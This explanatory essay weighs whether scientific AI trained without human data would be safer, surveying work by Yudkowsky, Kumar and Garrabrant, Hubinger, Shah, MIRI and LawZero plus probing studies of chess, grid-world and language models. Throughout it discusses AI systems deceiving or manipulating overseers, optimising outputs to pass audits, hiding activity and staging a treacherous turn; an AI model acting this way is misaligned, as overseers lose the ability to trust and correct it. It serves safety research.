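# Training data and models of agents: do scientific AI systems learn anything about minds?

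## The case for scientific models that know nothing of people

Some people hope that scientific AI will be safer if it knows nothing of people. A model that learns only from physical problems, such as how a protein folds or how a storm moves, has no evident need to represent the people who built it. Proponents argue that if it does not represent them, it cannot deliberately deceive them, and they can put more trust in its results. They claim that a large class of failures depends on knowledge of minds and that a model without this knowledge would be less prone to them, though they rarely claim that it would be harmless.

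### An AI kept from modelling minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an early version of the idea in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about getting AI systems to do what people intend (AI alignment). The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. The designers of a behaviourist genie keep it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows, but they don't limit how deeply it understands materials and machines. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of inner mental states.

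On Arbital, Yudkowsky lists four problems that come with a detailed understanding of minds: simulated people who might be conscious and suffer ("mindcrime"), deception and manipulation of the programmers, recursive self-improvement, and the modelling of distant hostile superintelligences. He explains the last in a list of design principles from a later work of fiction, reprinted in the forum post *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. A system that reasons carefully about a hostile mind may come to suspect that such a mind has confined it, and may then change its work to suit the imagined captor. Several other safeguards should prevent this, but a system that models no minds never starts reasoning about a hostile one.

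Yudkowsky sketches two ways to build such a genie. Engineers could install a mechanism that detects when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds and diverts it to the approved class of models. It would have to catch every attempt to model a human or anything humans have partly affected, including city air, farmland and much of the climate record. Engineers could instead assemble the AI from known algorithms, without self-improvement, and have human monitors approve each new subject, never approving human psychology. This works only while the monitors keep up, and they will not if the system opens a new domain every second.

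Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the entry that the idea was not yet worth much thought. He said he would be shocked if anyone gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He argued that if developers have an AI roughly under control and then lose control because it starts thinking about people, something was already deeply wrong with it and would have caused harm in another way. Yudkowsky's entry partly answers this second point. He concedes that a behaviourist genie would still need most of the other safety work, including corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. The restriction is therefore a second barrier, which can be worth having even if developers would never want to depend on it.

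### Audits, bugs and unexpected agents

Developers can deliberately design an AI to know nothing of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, asked what difference it makes whether developers use models of people in building an AI. By a human model they mean any learned stand-in for human thought or judgement, such as an accurate predictor of which outcomes people would approve of. They distinguish this from what people actually want on reflection, and most of the problems they describe come from differences between the two.

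Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose that engineers ask a very capable AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should build one of these designs depends on whether the AI contains a model of human judgement. A design that looks good to people is decent evidence of a good design if the AI has no such model. But if it has one, the design may look good because the AI has in effect been aiming for the engineers' approval.

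Bayes' rule can show the size of the effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all candidate designs are good and that every good design looks good. If one bad design in ten also looks good, then a design that passes inspection is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system then learns what inspectors like, so that eight bad designs in ten look good, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. The inspectors are as careful as before, but their approval is weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more mutual information there is between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement, the less independent the audit is. They compare the system to a student who prepares from past papers, whose mark is then a less reliable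 measure of how well they know the subject.

They admit that ignorance of people does not remove the problem. When a design fails inspection, engineers will reject it, debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours flaws that inspectors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure weaker, because it acts once per round of debugging while a system that optimises against a human model feels the pressure at every step. That seems right as a comparison. It also means that the advantage shrinks the more often developers retrain against their own judgement. (The example has a weakness too, which they acknowledge: a transit system is for people, so the task itself carries some information about them.)

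Kumar and Garrabrant next argue that the information a system holds matters if it has bugs, since developers may have a sound theory of safe AI and still implement it badly. One slip could turn a bounded task into the unlimited pursuit of some objective, and another could reverse the objective's sign. A puzzle-solver with both faults would behave strangely, but an optimiser of human values would seek out what people most dread. Encoding values in a powerful system also gives outsiders something to threaten, if they can gain by manipulating it. These arguments concern how bad the worst outcomes are, and Kumar and Garrabrant word their conclusion that way. They give little reason to think that a system ignorant of people would fail less often, and an unlimited puzzle-solver that sought to use all available matter for its puzzles would still be very bad.

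A good psychological model of the people involved also makes manipulation easier, including hiding activity from an overseer, finding holes in a security system and persuading an operator. A system with accurate models of humans is, in their phrase, "close" in design space to one that uses those models against them, so a small error in building the first could produce the second.

Modelling humans may also produce unexpected agents. People pursue goals, and a system that must predict them well may end up running something like a goal-pursuer inside itself, because a search for the best way to predict a planner includes planners among its candidates. Such a subsystem might have aims that nobody chose. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this more likely, but only slightly. They make a similar point about mindcrime, since a model of a human might share whatever makes humans matter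 morally.

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves give the strongest reply to these arguments, which is that it isn't obvious what one would do with a powerful AI that knows nothing of people. Even if it can prove theorems or manufacture with atomic precision, someone still has to use those abilities to create a good future, and turn vague human wishes into exact tasks that make no reference to humans. Written objectives nearly always leave out something that people care about, which is why so many safety proposals have the machine interpret human wishes. Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard their case as decisive. They conclude that developers should decide early whether to model humans, since it is worth doing either very well or not at all, and they ask for more practical work on building AI without human models.

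### What it takes to deceive an overseer

A model would have to represent people in order to deceive them, and most of the later debate depends on this link. If a protein-design model somehow had a reason to get a harmful design past review, it would have to represent that a review exists, that its output goes to someone who can reject it or retrain the model, and that things will be different once the design is in use. This is situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is an AI that people train, test and deploy. The model would also have to represent what the reviewer already believes, which checks she is likely to run, and which false belief a given output would leave her with. This is theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes or wants, including false beliefs.

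The scenario that worries safety researchers most is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. For this, the AI's situational awareness and theory of mind must both work well. A model without situational awareness has no grounds for behaving differently under test, and a model with situational awareness but no theory of mind may know that it is being tested but can only guess what would pass. Training on a table of amino-acid sequences does not provide either ability in any obvious way.

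There are two gaps in this reasoning. First, outputs can mislead people even if nothing in the system represents a person, as happens when engineers keep rejecting the flaws they notice. A test for theory of mind would not detect this. Second, a system that understood agents in general might work out that something is running its sandbox and act against it without ever learning that it is human. Garrabrant has granted this point. He finds thinking about agents in general less alarming than thinking about humans, but still alarming, and he does not know whether a very powerful system could do without it. The barrier would then have to exclude the whole subject of agency, which is broader than human psychology and probably harder to keep out.

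### A model confined to science

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, turned the idea into a training proposal called "STEM AI", described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which read a network's internal workings, to make sure that it considers nothing outside its sandbox. The hope is that the system would be very strong on such problems but much less able to trick people than a system with rich models of human behaviour.

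Hubinger asks the same four questions of every proposal, and STEM AI does better on some than on others. One concerns outer alignment, or whether we would like a model that perfectly pursued the training objective. He thinks we probably would not, because the best possible solver of scientific problems would have reasons to gather resources and resist interference whatever the problems were, which would set it against people. The safety therefore has to come from inner alignment, which here means making sure that training produces something other than that ideal solver.

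The sandbox helps here but isn't enough. A model that considers only what is inside the sandbox may still build further models, which may consider what is outside it. Hubinger sees two remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach an objective, or they could allow only "myopic" search, in which the model picks its output by a fixed standard without considering the output's effects. He expects either condition to be easier to enforce when the model has no humans to represent, for much the same reason that Kumar and Garrabrant gave about unexpected agents.

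He thinks scientific models that know nothing of people could be competitive, though he leaves open whether machine learning will handle hard scientific problems as readily as it handles language. Protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could cure major illnesses, so a developer who wants those benefits may not mind forgoing the benefits of other AI.

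Hubinger's most serious objection is that STEM AI can't help align the next advanced AI, which is one plausible use for the first. It is the only one of the eleven proposals he says this about. Its safety depends on never modeling humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires modeling them. STEM AI would therefore speed up technology without improving our understanding of alignment. The result could be what Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, in which powerful AI becomes easy to build before anyone knows how to build it safely. Hubinger mentions two ways out. Developers might use the wealth and strategic advantage from a STEM AI to invest heavily in alignment, or they might apply it to technologies that help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. He calls the prospects of the second quite unclear. The objection is about strategy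 rather than the safety of the model itself, but it may matter more than the technical doubts to anyone who wants such models as a way through a dangerous period.

### Telling physics from people

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the question again with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. In 2019 Garrabrant had worried that a small fault could turn modelling people into manipulating them. He still believed that, but he was now most concerned that an overseer looking inside a system would find it hard to tell which of the two it was doing.

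Garrabrant thought that with perhaps twenty years of real effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models humans to manipulate them from one that models humans for the legitimate purpose its developers intended. The sensible rule is therefore to allow thought about physics and forbid all thought about people. An overseer would then need to check only whether information about humans is present, not what it is for. Garrabrant admitted that no good measure of this existed. Ordinary mutual information is intractable to compute in such a system, and he suspected that nobody had yet invented the right concept.

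I think this argument is better than the one from small faults, because Christiano's objection does not refute it.

This argument is stronger than the one from small faults, because it partly avoids Christiano's objection. Garrabrant only has to claim that overseers could no longer check a well-controlled AI once it learned about people, not that learning about people would make it behave badly.

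Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, though he had more faith in oversight generally. He thought that how much a system models people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback, but he conceded that when people grade a system's reasoning as well as its results, the system learns about them from the grades. He guessed that this might multiply a physics system's information about people tenfold, a number he said he had made up, but add only 1% to a marketing system's. The developer of a physics AI therefore has to choose between two risks. If people supervise the reasoning, the system loses some of the ignorance of people that was supposed to make it safe. If they don't, something like an evolutionary search has to discover how to reason, and what it finds may be alien and hard to follow. Garrabrant regarded these as different kinds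 of risk, would not say which was larger, and wanted people to study both.

Shah mostly accepted that a system somewhat more capable than people would not carry out a treacherous turn if it knew nothing about them. His main worry was about far more capable systems, where he found a science-only system much more frightening than one developed under human oversight. If a science-only system has goals, more resources will usually help it achieve them. To get resources, it must learn about the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then turn on them. With a system developed under human oversight, one can at least hope that training has instilled the aim of helping.

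A network that maps a protein sequence to a shape and then stops has no evident goals and no occasion to go on learning. Shah's fear fits an open-ended scientific agent much better. Garrabrant did not want the approach to last forever, since human values have to enter at some point, and both men were willing to call it a way of postponing the problem. But they disagreed about its chances of success. Considering the whole plan, Shah thought relying on human oversight was more than a hundred times likelier to work, partly because he doubted that a system could easily learn general reasoning without human examples. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

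MIRI wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, but its *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from September 2025, describes what it would try if it had to run a single international project. A weak AI would read the medical literature and extract the bare facts into a special-purpose language, and developers would train a new AI on those facts alone. They would not train it directly on biology papers, because papers mention a larger world and their detail reveals much about their authors. The developers would stop at the first warning sign of the sort that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, already showed. MIRI does not expect the new AI to stay ignorant, because the "facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world." It expects a system that keeps getting better at medicine to eventually infer that world, including the people who might switch it off. But such a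 system would become dangerous later than one that studies programming, game theory or human psychology, perhaps late enough to yield cures for cancer first. Even so, MIRI calls the project extremely dangerous and would prefer that nobody try it.

### AlphaFold as the safe alternative

Other advocates are more confident, and they can point to a working example, AlphaFold, DeepMind's model that predicts protein shapes. At the 2025 Web Summit conference, the physicist Max Tegmark described three "superpowers" of AI: intelligence in a domain, generality and autonomy. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, he counts AlphaFold among the controllable tools that have only one or two of these and so pose no existential threat. In *Provably Safe AI*, a November 2025 talk, Tegmark said that such tools could do much of the work of curing cancer. According to Kris Yotam's wiki article on their 2025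 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares would halt large-scale development of general AI but might exempt narrow systems like AlphaFold.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the fullest case in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025). He argues that nuclear physics does not need an artificial physicist because it has human physicists, who would do better work with better tools. He admits that cures will take longer this way and considers that a real drawback. He accepts the delay because humanity can build more general systems later if it learns to do so safely.

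These arguments support the older view, but for different reasons. Tegmark's list of safe tools also includes self-driving cars, which must anticipate pedestrians to be useful. On this account, a tool is safe because it is narrow or lacks autonomy, even if it knows a fair amount about people. AlphaFold meets this test and the older view's test of knowing nothing about people, so its good record doesn't show which test matters.

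Critics dispute the claim that little would be lost. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* that no amount of medical research could have produced an MRI scanner in 1925, because other industries first had to develop large supplies of liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers. They expect future medicine to depend in the same way on a much larger economy, which they think only a broad workforce of AI agents could build. The three run Mechanize, a company that sells training environments for automating software engineering, so they have an interest in the answer. Their history is sound, but it concerns what narrow tools can achieve, not safety. A narrow tool can also finish the task it was built for. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind dissolved the group behind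 AlphaFold in August 2026, when the system had largely done so, and that researchers elsewhere carried the work forward.

### A predictor that models people and wants nothing

Deception requires a motive as well as knowledge, and LawZero, the research organisation led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has chosen to remove the motive. Its "Scientist AI" is meant to explain everything we observe, including human behaviour, without preferring one outcome to another. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want a system with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

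The central component of LawZero's system takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. It might assign a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for example. It learns from human text, but only after a step called contextualisation, which rewrites most assertions as reports of who said what, and when. The false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a true report that Ptolemy wrote it. The predictor should therefore learn about human purposes without learning to pursue them. It learns more about the people who write flat-earth pages from every such page in its training data. This is nearly the reverse of MIRI's approach, which removes the authors from the data.

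The other main safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that no training signal may depend on what the system's predictions cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who must forecast Brazil's World Cup result and can guarantee a correct forecast by predicting defeat and playing badly. If training never rewards a prediction for its effects, it gives the system no incentive to make its predictions come true in this way.

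Knowledge of people also makes the design useful as a guard. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates the probability that releasing it would cause harm. If that probability is 30%, the system returns no prediction. A model of chemistry alone could make the first estimate but not the second.

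The drawback is that this approach depends entirely on the system having no goals. If it acquired a preference during training, it would already have a detailed model of human beings to use in pursuing it, which is the situation Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. Fornasiere and colleagues hope that a second component, which must give causal explanations that people can inspect, would make such a preference harder to hide. They say that one step in the training scheme, getting accurate answers about what would happen if the system gave a different prediction, remains an open problem. Bengio also worries about the owners of such systems, and told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons."

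In 2020, Hubinger doubted that anyone can cleanly separate modelling from optimisation. The doubt concerned a different proposal, but it is also a basic difficulty for this design. To predict the best action for some agent in some situation, a world model seemingly has to search for that action. A model that predicts people will have to do this constantly, because people are always looking for the best thing to do, while a model that predicts protein shapes may never have to.

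## The case that the origin of the data decides, not its form

Advocates of science-only AI tend to sort training data by form, separating human writing from sequences, structures and measurements. Another view is that data should be sorted by what produced them. A network learns to predict its training data, and if people or other agents helped produce those data, representing those agents may lower its error. On this view, it makes no difference whether the data are words, chess moves or readings from an air monitor. A table of traffic counts, for example, records thousands of people's decisions every hour, even though it contains no prose. English sentences that a program assembled at random would teach a network nothing about an author's aims.

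*Thoughts on Human Models* contains an early form of the idea, under the name "implicit human models". Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even tasks that look independent of people carry a little information about the motives behind them. A set of abstract puzzles, for example, carries information about the person who designed it, and more if the puzzles encode some human problem in disguise. They also expected an AI that trains in a virtual world generated by a program to be much less likely to develop human models than one that trains on text and video, which have little in common as formats but are both made by people.

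Shah's claim that the task largely determines how much a system models people also supports this view. For a predictor, this is close to a claim about data, because a predictor's task is to reproduce its data. Two networks might receive the same chess position, with one predicting the best move and the other predicting a club player's move. Only the second could improve its predictions by modeling the player.

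### How much an agent variable can save

An agent variable is an internal quantity that stands for a particular agent's goal, skill or policy and helps a model predict. Information theory sets a ceiling on how much it can help. Let Y be the target, such as tomorrow's pollution level, and let X be the physical inputs, such as the weather. Let A be the fact about agents that the variable stands for. The entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains once X is known. It is also the lowest average error that any predictor can reach from X alone, if the error on each case is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. A predictor that also has A can get down to H(Y | X, A). The difference is

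I(A; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, A),

which is called the conditional mutual information between A and Y given X. It is the most that A can save, in bits per prediction, for a predictor that already makes the best use of X.

Suppose that, given the weather, pollution is high with probability 0.6 on weekdays and 0.3 at weekends. Five days in seven are weekdays, so a forecaster who ignores the day should give a probability of (5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3) / 7, or about 0.514. The uncertainty at that probability is 0.999 bits, almost as much as for a fair coin. It is 0.971 bits at 0.6 and 0.881 bits at 0.3, for an average of 0.945 over the week. Knowing the type of day therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.054 bits per forecast.

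That is only about 5% of the uncertainty, but one forecast a day at each of a thousand stations for ten years would save nearly 200,000 bits in total, and a network needs very few numbers to store a weekly cycle. Lower pollution at weekends is a human trace, a pattern that human activity causes in data, and the records behind real air-pollution models may contain many such traces. In protein folding, by contrast, if the fold depends only on the protein's sequence and chemistry, then H(Y | X) stays the same whatever A we add. Knowing why a biologist submitted the sequence, for example, would not improve the prediction.

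The condition on X is important here. When Garrabrant suggested checking systems for something like mutual information with people, Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, objected that this test was too easy to meet. He proposed counting only the information about humans that remains once physics and other background facts are given. A model of rainfall, for example, gives some information about people, because rain makes them carry umbrellas, but we wouldn't say it models them. Hobson thought his measure would still detect a system that did model people, because a lot of random noise went into human psychology and physics alone does not imply the result. His measure can differ from I(A; Y | X), because it concerns what a finished system contains, while I(A; Y | X) concerns what the system's training rewards.

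A network seldom receives A directly. It has to infer A from something else in its input, such as a date or a player's earlier moves. If that other input is related to Y only through A, it can't improve the prediction of Y more than A itself would.

### Why writing favours agent variables

Human writing offers an unusually large saving of this kind. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy encyclopedia to explain why. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten of one author's statements. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, with the three kinds of author equally common, and trained a small network to predict the next statement without any information about who wrote each article. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the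 network's internal activations as input. From the activations at the fifth position in an article, the probe identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy.

If the two sets are equally large and share no statements, knowing that an author believes only one set halves the number of candidates for the next statement and so saves one bit. Knowing that an author is credulous saves nothing. The average saving is two-thirds of a bit per statement, about twelve times the saving in the pollution example. On the same assumption, the probe was about as accurate as possible. A credulous author draws five statements from the same set one time in sixteen, and even an ideal reader then guesses wrong. Credulous authors write a third of the articles, so an ideal reader is right 47 times in 48 (97.9%).

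The network also used what it had inferred. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for authors who wrote statements from the first set, the network produced such statements 89% of the time.

The web resembles this encyclopedia. Its pages contradict one another, but each page usually has a single author whose beliefs are more or less coherent. Andreas imagines a text arguing that rutabagas are sentient. The claim is false and rare, but to predict the rest of the argument well, a model needs some estimate of what else its author believes. He also cites a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network never received the star ratings, but one of its units predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Current language models match people on many tests of theory of mind, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports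 that simple changes to a test's format can make the models fail.

Andreas uses "belief" and "desire" in a thin sense. A belief is a part of an agent's state that has high mutual information with what the agent has observed. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but has high mutual information with the agent's actions. Neither definition mentions language, so the argument should apply equally to agents who leave other kinds of record.

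### Players, pathfinders and automata

Chess games that people have played online are one such record. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on 16 million of these games. The networks started from random weights, received the moves in standard notation and learned only to predict the next character. Karvonen then trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, and on the larger network it was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%, so part of the signal can be recovered from the notation without training the network, but training added a good deal.

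To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen subtracted its average activations over 2,000 games between weak players from its average over 2,000 games between strong ones. Karvonen then added the resulting "skill vector" to the network's activations while it played the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. Its win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3% from the normal starting position, but from 16.7% to 43.2% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that a random opening looks like weak play, so the network predicts more weak moves. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Subtracting a skill vector cut the win rate from the normal starting position to 11.9%, but this is weaker evidence than the improvement, since many ways of disturbing a network would make it play worse.

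Earlier researchers had trained a similar network on random legal games of Othello. It too learned to track the board, but there was no player skill for it to estimate, because no player had chosen the moves. Both networks were trained on bare lists of moves, and they differ in this respect because their games came from different sources.

The strongest predictors of human chess moves now come from the Maia series. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced the latest model, Maia-3, and *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined its predecessor, Maia-2. Maia-2 receives the player's rating as an input, so unlike Karvonen's network it did not have to infer skill. Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about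 96% accurate whatever the rating. The researchers then retrained only the output layer to choose the best move, which raised the model's success rate in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%.

Maia-2 therefore still represents threats that it predicts a weak player will overlook. Separating how things are from how somebody will act is one ingredient of theory of mind, though this result does not show that Maia-2 represents what the player believes. The experiment also shows that a narrow model can represent more than its weak answers suggest. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds that a higher skill rating brings deeper layers of Maia-3 into use, and compares this with how stronger human players plan further ahead.

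Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, had come closer to modelling belief several years earlier, with a network that received no language. Their ToMnet took in records of artificial agents moving around small grid worlds and predicted what each agent would do next. From a few past episodes, it could infer which of four objects an agent preferred. It also separated one group of agents into two kinds the researchers had not known about, those that followed walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right.

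They then adapted the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must say where Sally will look for an object that somebody moved while she was away. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object but had to visit another spot first. When it arrived, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only a window of 5 × 5 squares, while ToMnet received the whole grid. ToMnet predicted that the agent would go back to the old location if the swap had happened out of its sight, but would be much less likely to if it had seen the swap. The general pattern held even when ToMnet's training data contained no swaps.

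ToMnet's designers helped it by building separate components for an agent's character and its current mental state, and they had to train it on the agents' own reports to get it to report beliefs explicitly. It also captured the limits of an agent's field of view only roughly. But the agents were programs and the data contained no human writing, so the experiment is evidence against the view that only human text can teach a network to predict actions based on false beliefs.

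More recent experiments do without the special components. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary sequence models from scratch on records of agents that had to visit coloured locations in a certain order. The records contained observations and actions but no goals. In a grid world, a probe could still identify which goal an agent was pursuing, and its predictions became more certain as the agent moved. For each goal, the researchers then trained a small controller that altered the activations partway through the network. By switching the controllers on in the right order, they got the model to complete longer tasks than any in its training data.

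The same steering worked for a simulated four-legged robot whose actions were continuous commands to its joints. Its data were measurements and motor signals, about as far from prose as a record of behaviour can be. But the controllers learned from goal labels, so this result shows that the model is easy to steer by goal. The evidence that the model had represented goals on its own comes from the probe in the grid world.

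Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, asked whether a network represents several agents separately. They connected simple random automata so that each one's output fed into the other, and trained small transformers on the combined stream. They defined a "belief" as the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to an automaton's hidden states. A probe recovered the beliefs about each automaton almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced one belief with the corresponding belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied.

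Separate beliefs also take up much less space. In one set-up, each agent needs 8 numbers, so five agents need 40, whereas a single description of all five together could need 9⁵ − 1, or 59,048. A network of limited size may therefore benefit from representing agents separately, in addition to the accuracy it gains from representing them at all.

Two of their other results weaken the connection with people. They prove that any joint process with two streams of data can be described as two agents in feedback, which would include an ocean and the atmosphere above it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that transformers can divide data by source, but none that they can tell which sources have minds. When the researchers hid one agent's actions from the training data, the neat separation broke down, and the ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Scientific data usually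 hide human actions too. An air monitor, for example, records the fumes but not the drivers' decisions. If the toy result carries over, a scientific model could track human activity in a tangled form that a search for one clean variable per agent would miss.

### Calendars and habits

I(A; Y | X) is the value of a perfect representation of A, but a real network may be too small to learn one, or its training may end too soon. The skill probe was 88.6% accurate on Karvonen's smaller network and 90.5% on the larger one. In the experiments with automata, the beliefs formed over the first few hundred training steps and were near perfect by step 50,000. Those were strong patterns in clean data, and fainter ones presumably take longer. The formula can also understate the gain from A, because it assumes perfect use of the physical inputs. A predictor that uses them poorly might gain more.

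A simpler substitute can also capture the whole saving. In the pollution example, A might stand for the commuters' intention to drive to work, but a calendar would save the same 0.054 bits. If C is the day of the week, a model of the commuters can add at most I(A; Y | X, C), which is zero in the example because pollution there depends only on the weather and the type of day. In a real city it would be somewhat above zero because of public holidays, strikes and football matches, but a more detailed calendar and yesterday's traffic figures would probably recover much of that. A human trace in the data is therefore a poor reason to expect that a network will learn anything about minds, even though it is a good reason to expect that the network will learn a pattern in human activity.

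*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in a simulation designed so that mental states affect behavior. The simulated pedestrians choose among 24 destinations according to fixed preferences, and some wrongly believe that up to five destinations are closed. The researchers built a network with one channel for desires and another for beliefs, and trained both on the true values from the simulator. Removing the desire channel made the network much worse at predicting where a pedestrian was going, but removing the belief channel changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

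False beliefs changed where these pedestrians went, but the network seems to have got nearly all the information it could use from their habits and current routes. It detected false beliefs poorly, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of only about 33%, so a better detector might have helped more. In the grid version of the Sally-Anne test, by contrast, an agent's next move depended directly on whether it had seen the swap. How much a network gains from representing beliefs thus depends on how often people act on false ones in ways that their habits don't already predict. Doering and colleagues also point out that models of human movement can be statistically accurate without representing the mental states behind it.

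### The reply from proteins and molecules

Someone who hopes for scientific AI that learns nothing about people can accept all this and still argue that proteins are an exception. Agents, or automata standing in for them, produced the data in all of these experiments. Evolution produced most protein sequences, and chemistry determines how they fold, so protein data may contain almost no information about agents.

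The saving need not be exactly zero for a protein language model, which predicts the amino acids in a sequence and need not be trained on any human language. People decide which organisms to sequence, and they alter some proteins themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers had altered one in every thousand proteins in the training data. A variable that marks the altered ones has an entropy of about 0.011 bits, so it can save no more than that over a whole sequence. For a protein of 300 amino acids, this is less than 0.00004 bits per prediction, which is less than a thousandth of what the type of day saves the pollution forecaster.

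The network may still learn something of human origin, even with an average this small. Most of the improvement in prediction would come from the altered proteins, where recognising a standard insertion could make a whole run of amino acids nearly certain. A large network may well learn a rare pattern that helps so much when it appears. But the pattern would then play the same role as the calendar. Once the network has learned which amino acids tend to occur together, the engineer's reasons for putting them there would add little or nothing to its predictions.

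The reply has some force even where agent variables appear. Karvonen's network estimates the skill of the players in its data, but a list of chess moves contains no information that the network is an AI or that anybody trains it. Situational awareness would require data about the model's own circumstances, which a variable describing another agent does not provide.

Shah's point about the task implies that the exemption for proteins and molecules covers only certain prediction targets. Knowing chemists' intentions doesn't help a model predict whether two molecules will react. If developers retrain the model to predict which molecules chemists will choose to make next, the inputs can stay the same, but the answer now depends partly on the chemists' habits, budgets and tastes.

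## The case that scientific AI will be built on language models

A third view is that protein models may contain nothing about people but are a passing stage. On this view, developers will increasingly start from networks already trained on human writing, because that is the cheapest way to get good scientific models. Anyone who wants a model without information about people would then have to accept a weaker one.

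Shah gave the main argument for this in his 2021 discussion with Garrabrant. He regarded AlphaFold as proof that a system can solve some scientific problems without learning from people, but he would probably have bet against this kind of training producing a system that reasons well about science in general. Each piece of good decision-making that developers specify in advance shortens the evolution-like search they would otherwise need, and people can supply many such pieces by teaching the system directly. Shah expected learning from humans to be so much easier that it would be the best approach in most cases. He was talking about people giving feedback on a system's reasoning, but the argument applies at least as well to training on text, which contains an enormous number of worked examples of people reasoning.

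Garrabrant was less sure that people are such a good source. He said developers could build in some general facts about decision-making without copying anyone, and that ideas about how one ought to decide might be about as useful as a record of how humans do it. Shah disagreed, though not confidently.

*Speaking the Language of Science* (Li, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the practical work of building LOGOS, a generative model for chemistry and biology. LOGOS represents proteins, small molecules, chemical reactions and porous materials as strings in one shared notation, and it learns to predict the next symbol. The paper reports that LOGOS matches or beats specialised models on tasks such as designing a molecule to fit a pocket in a protein. It suggests that scientific AI may not need its own technical stack and could share architectures, training methods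 and computing infrastructure with language models.

A model can share those things with a language model without training on any human text. Karvonen's chess network had the same architecture as a language model and learned only from moves. LOGOS also starts from a language model's trained weights, which is what matters for knowledge of people. Li and colleagues' ablations favoured this choice, but a laboratory could adopt most of their programme and still start from random weights.

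### Ways of joining the two

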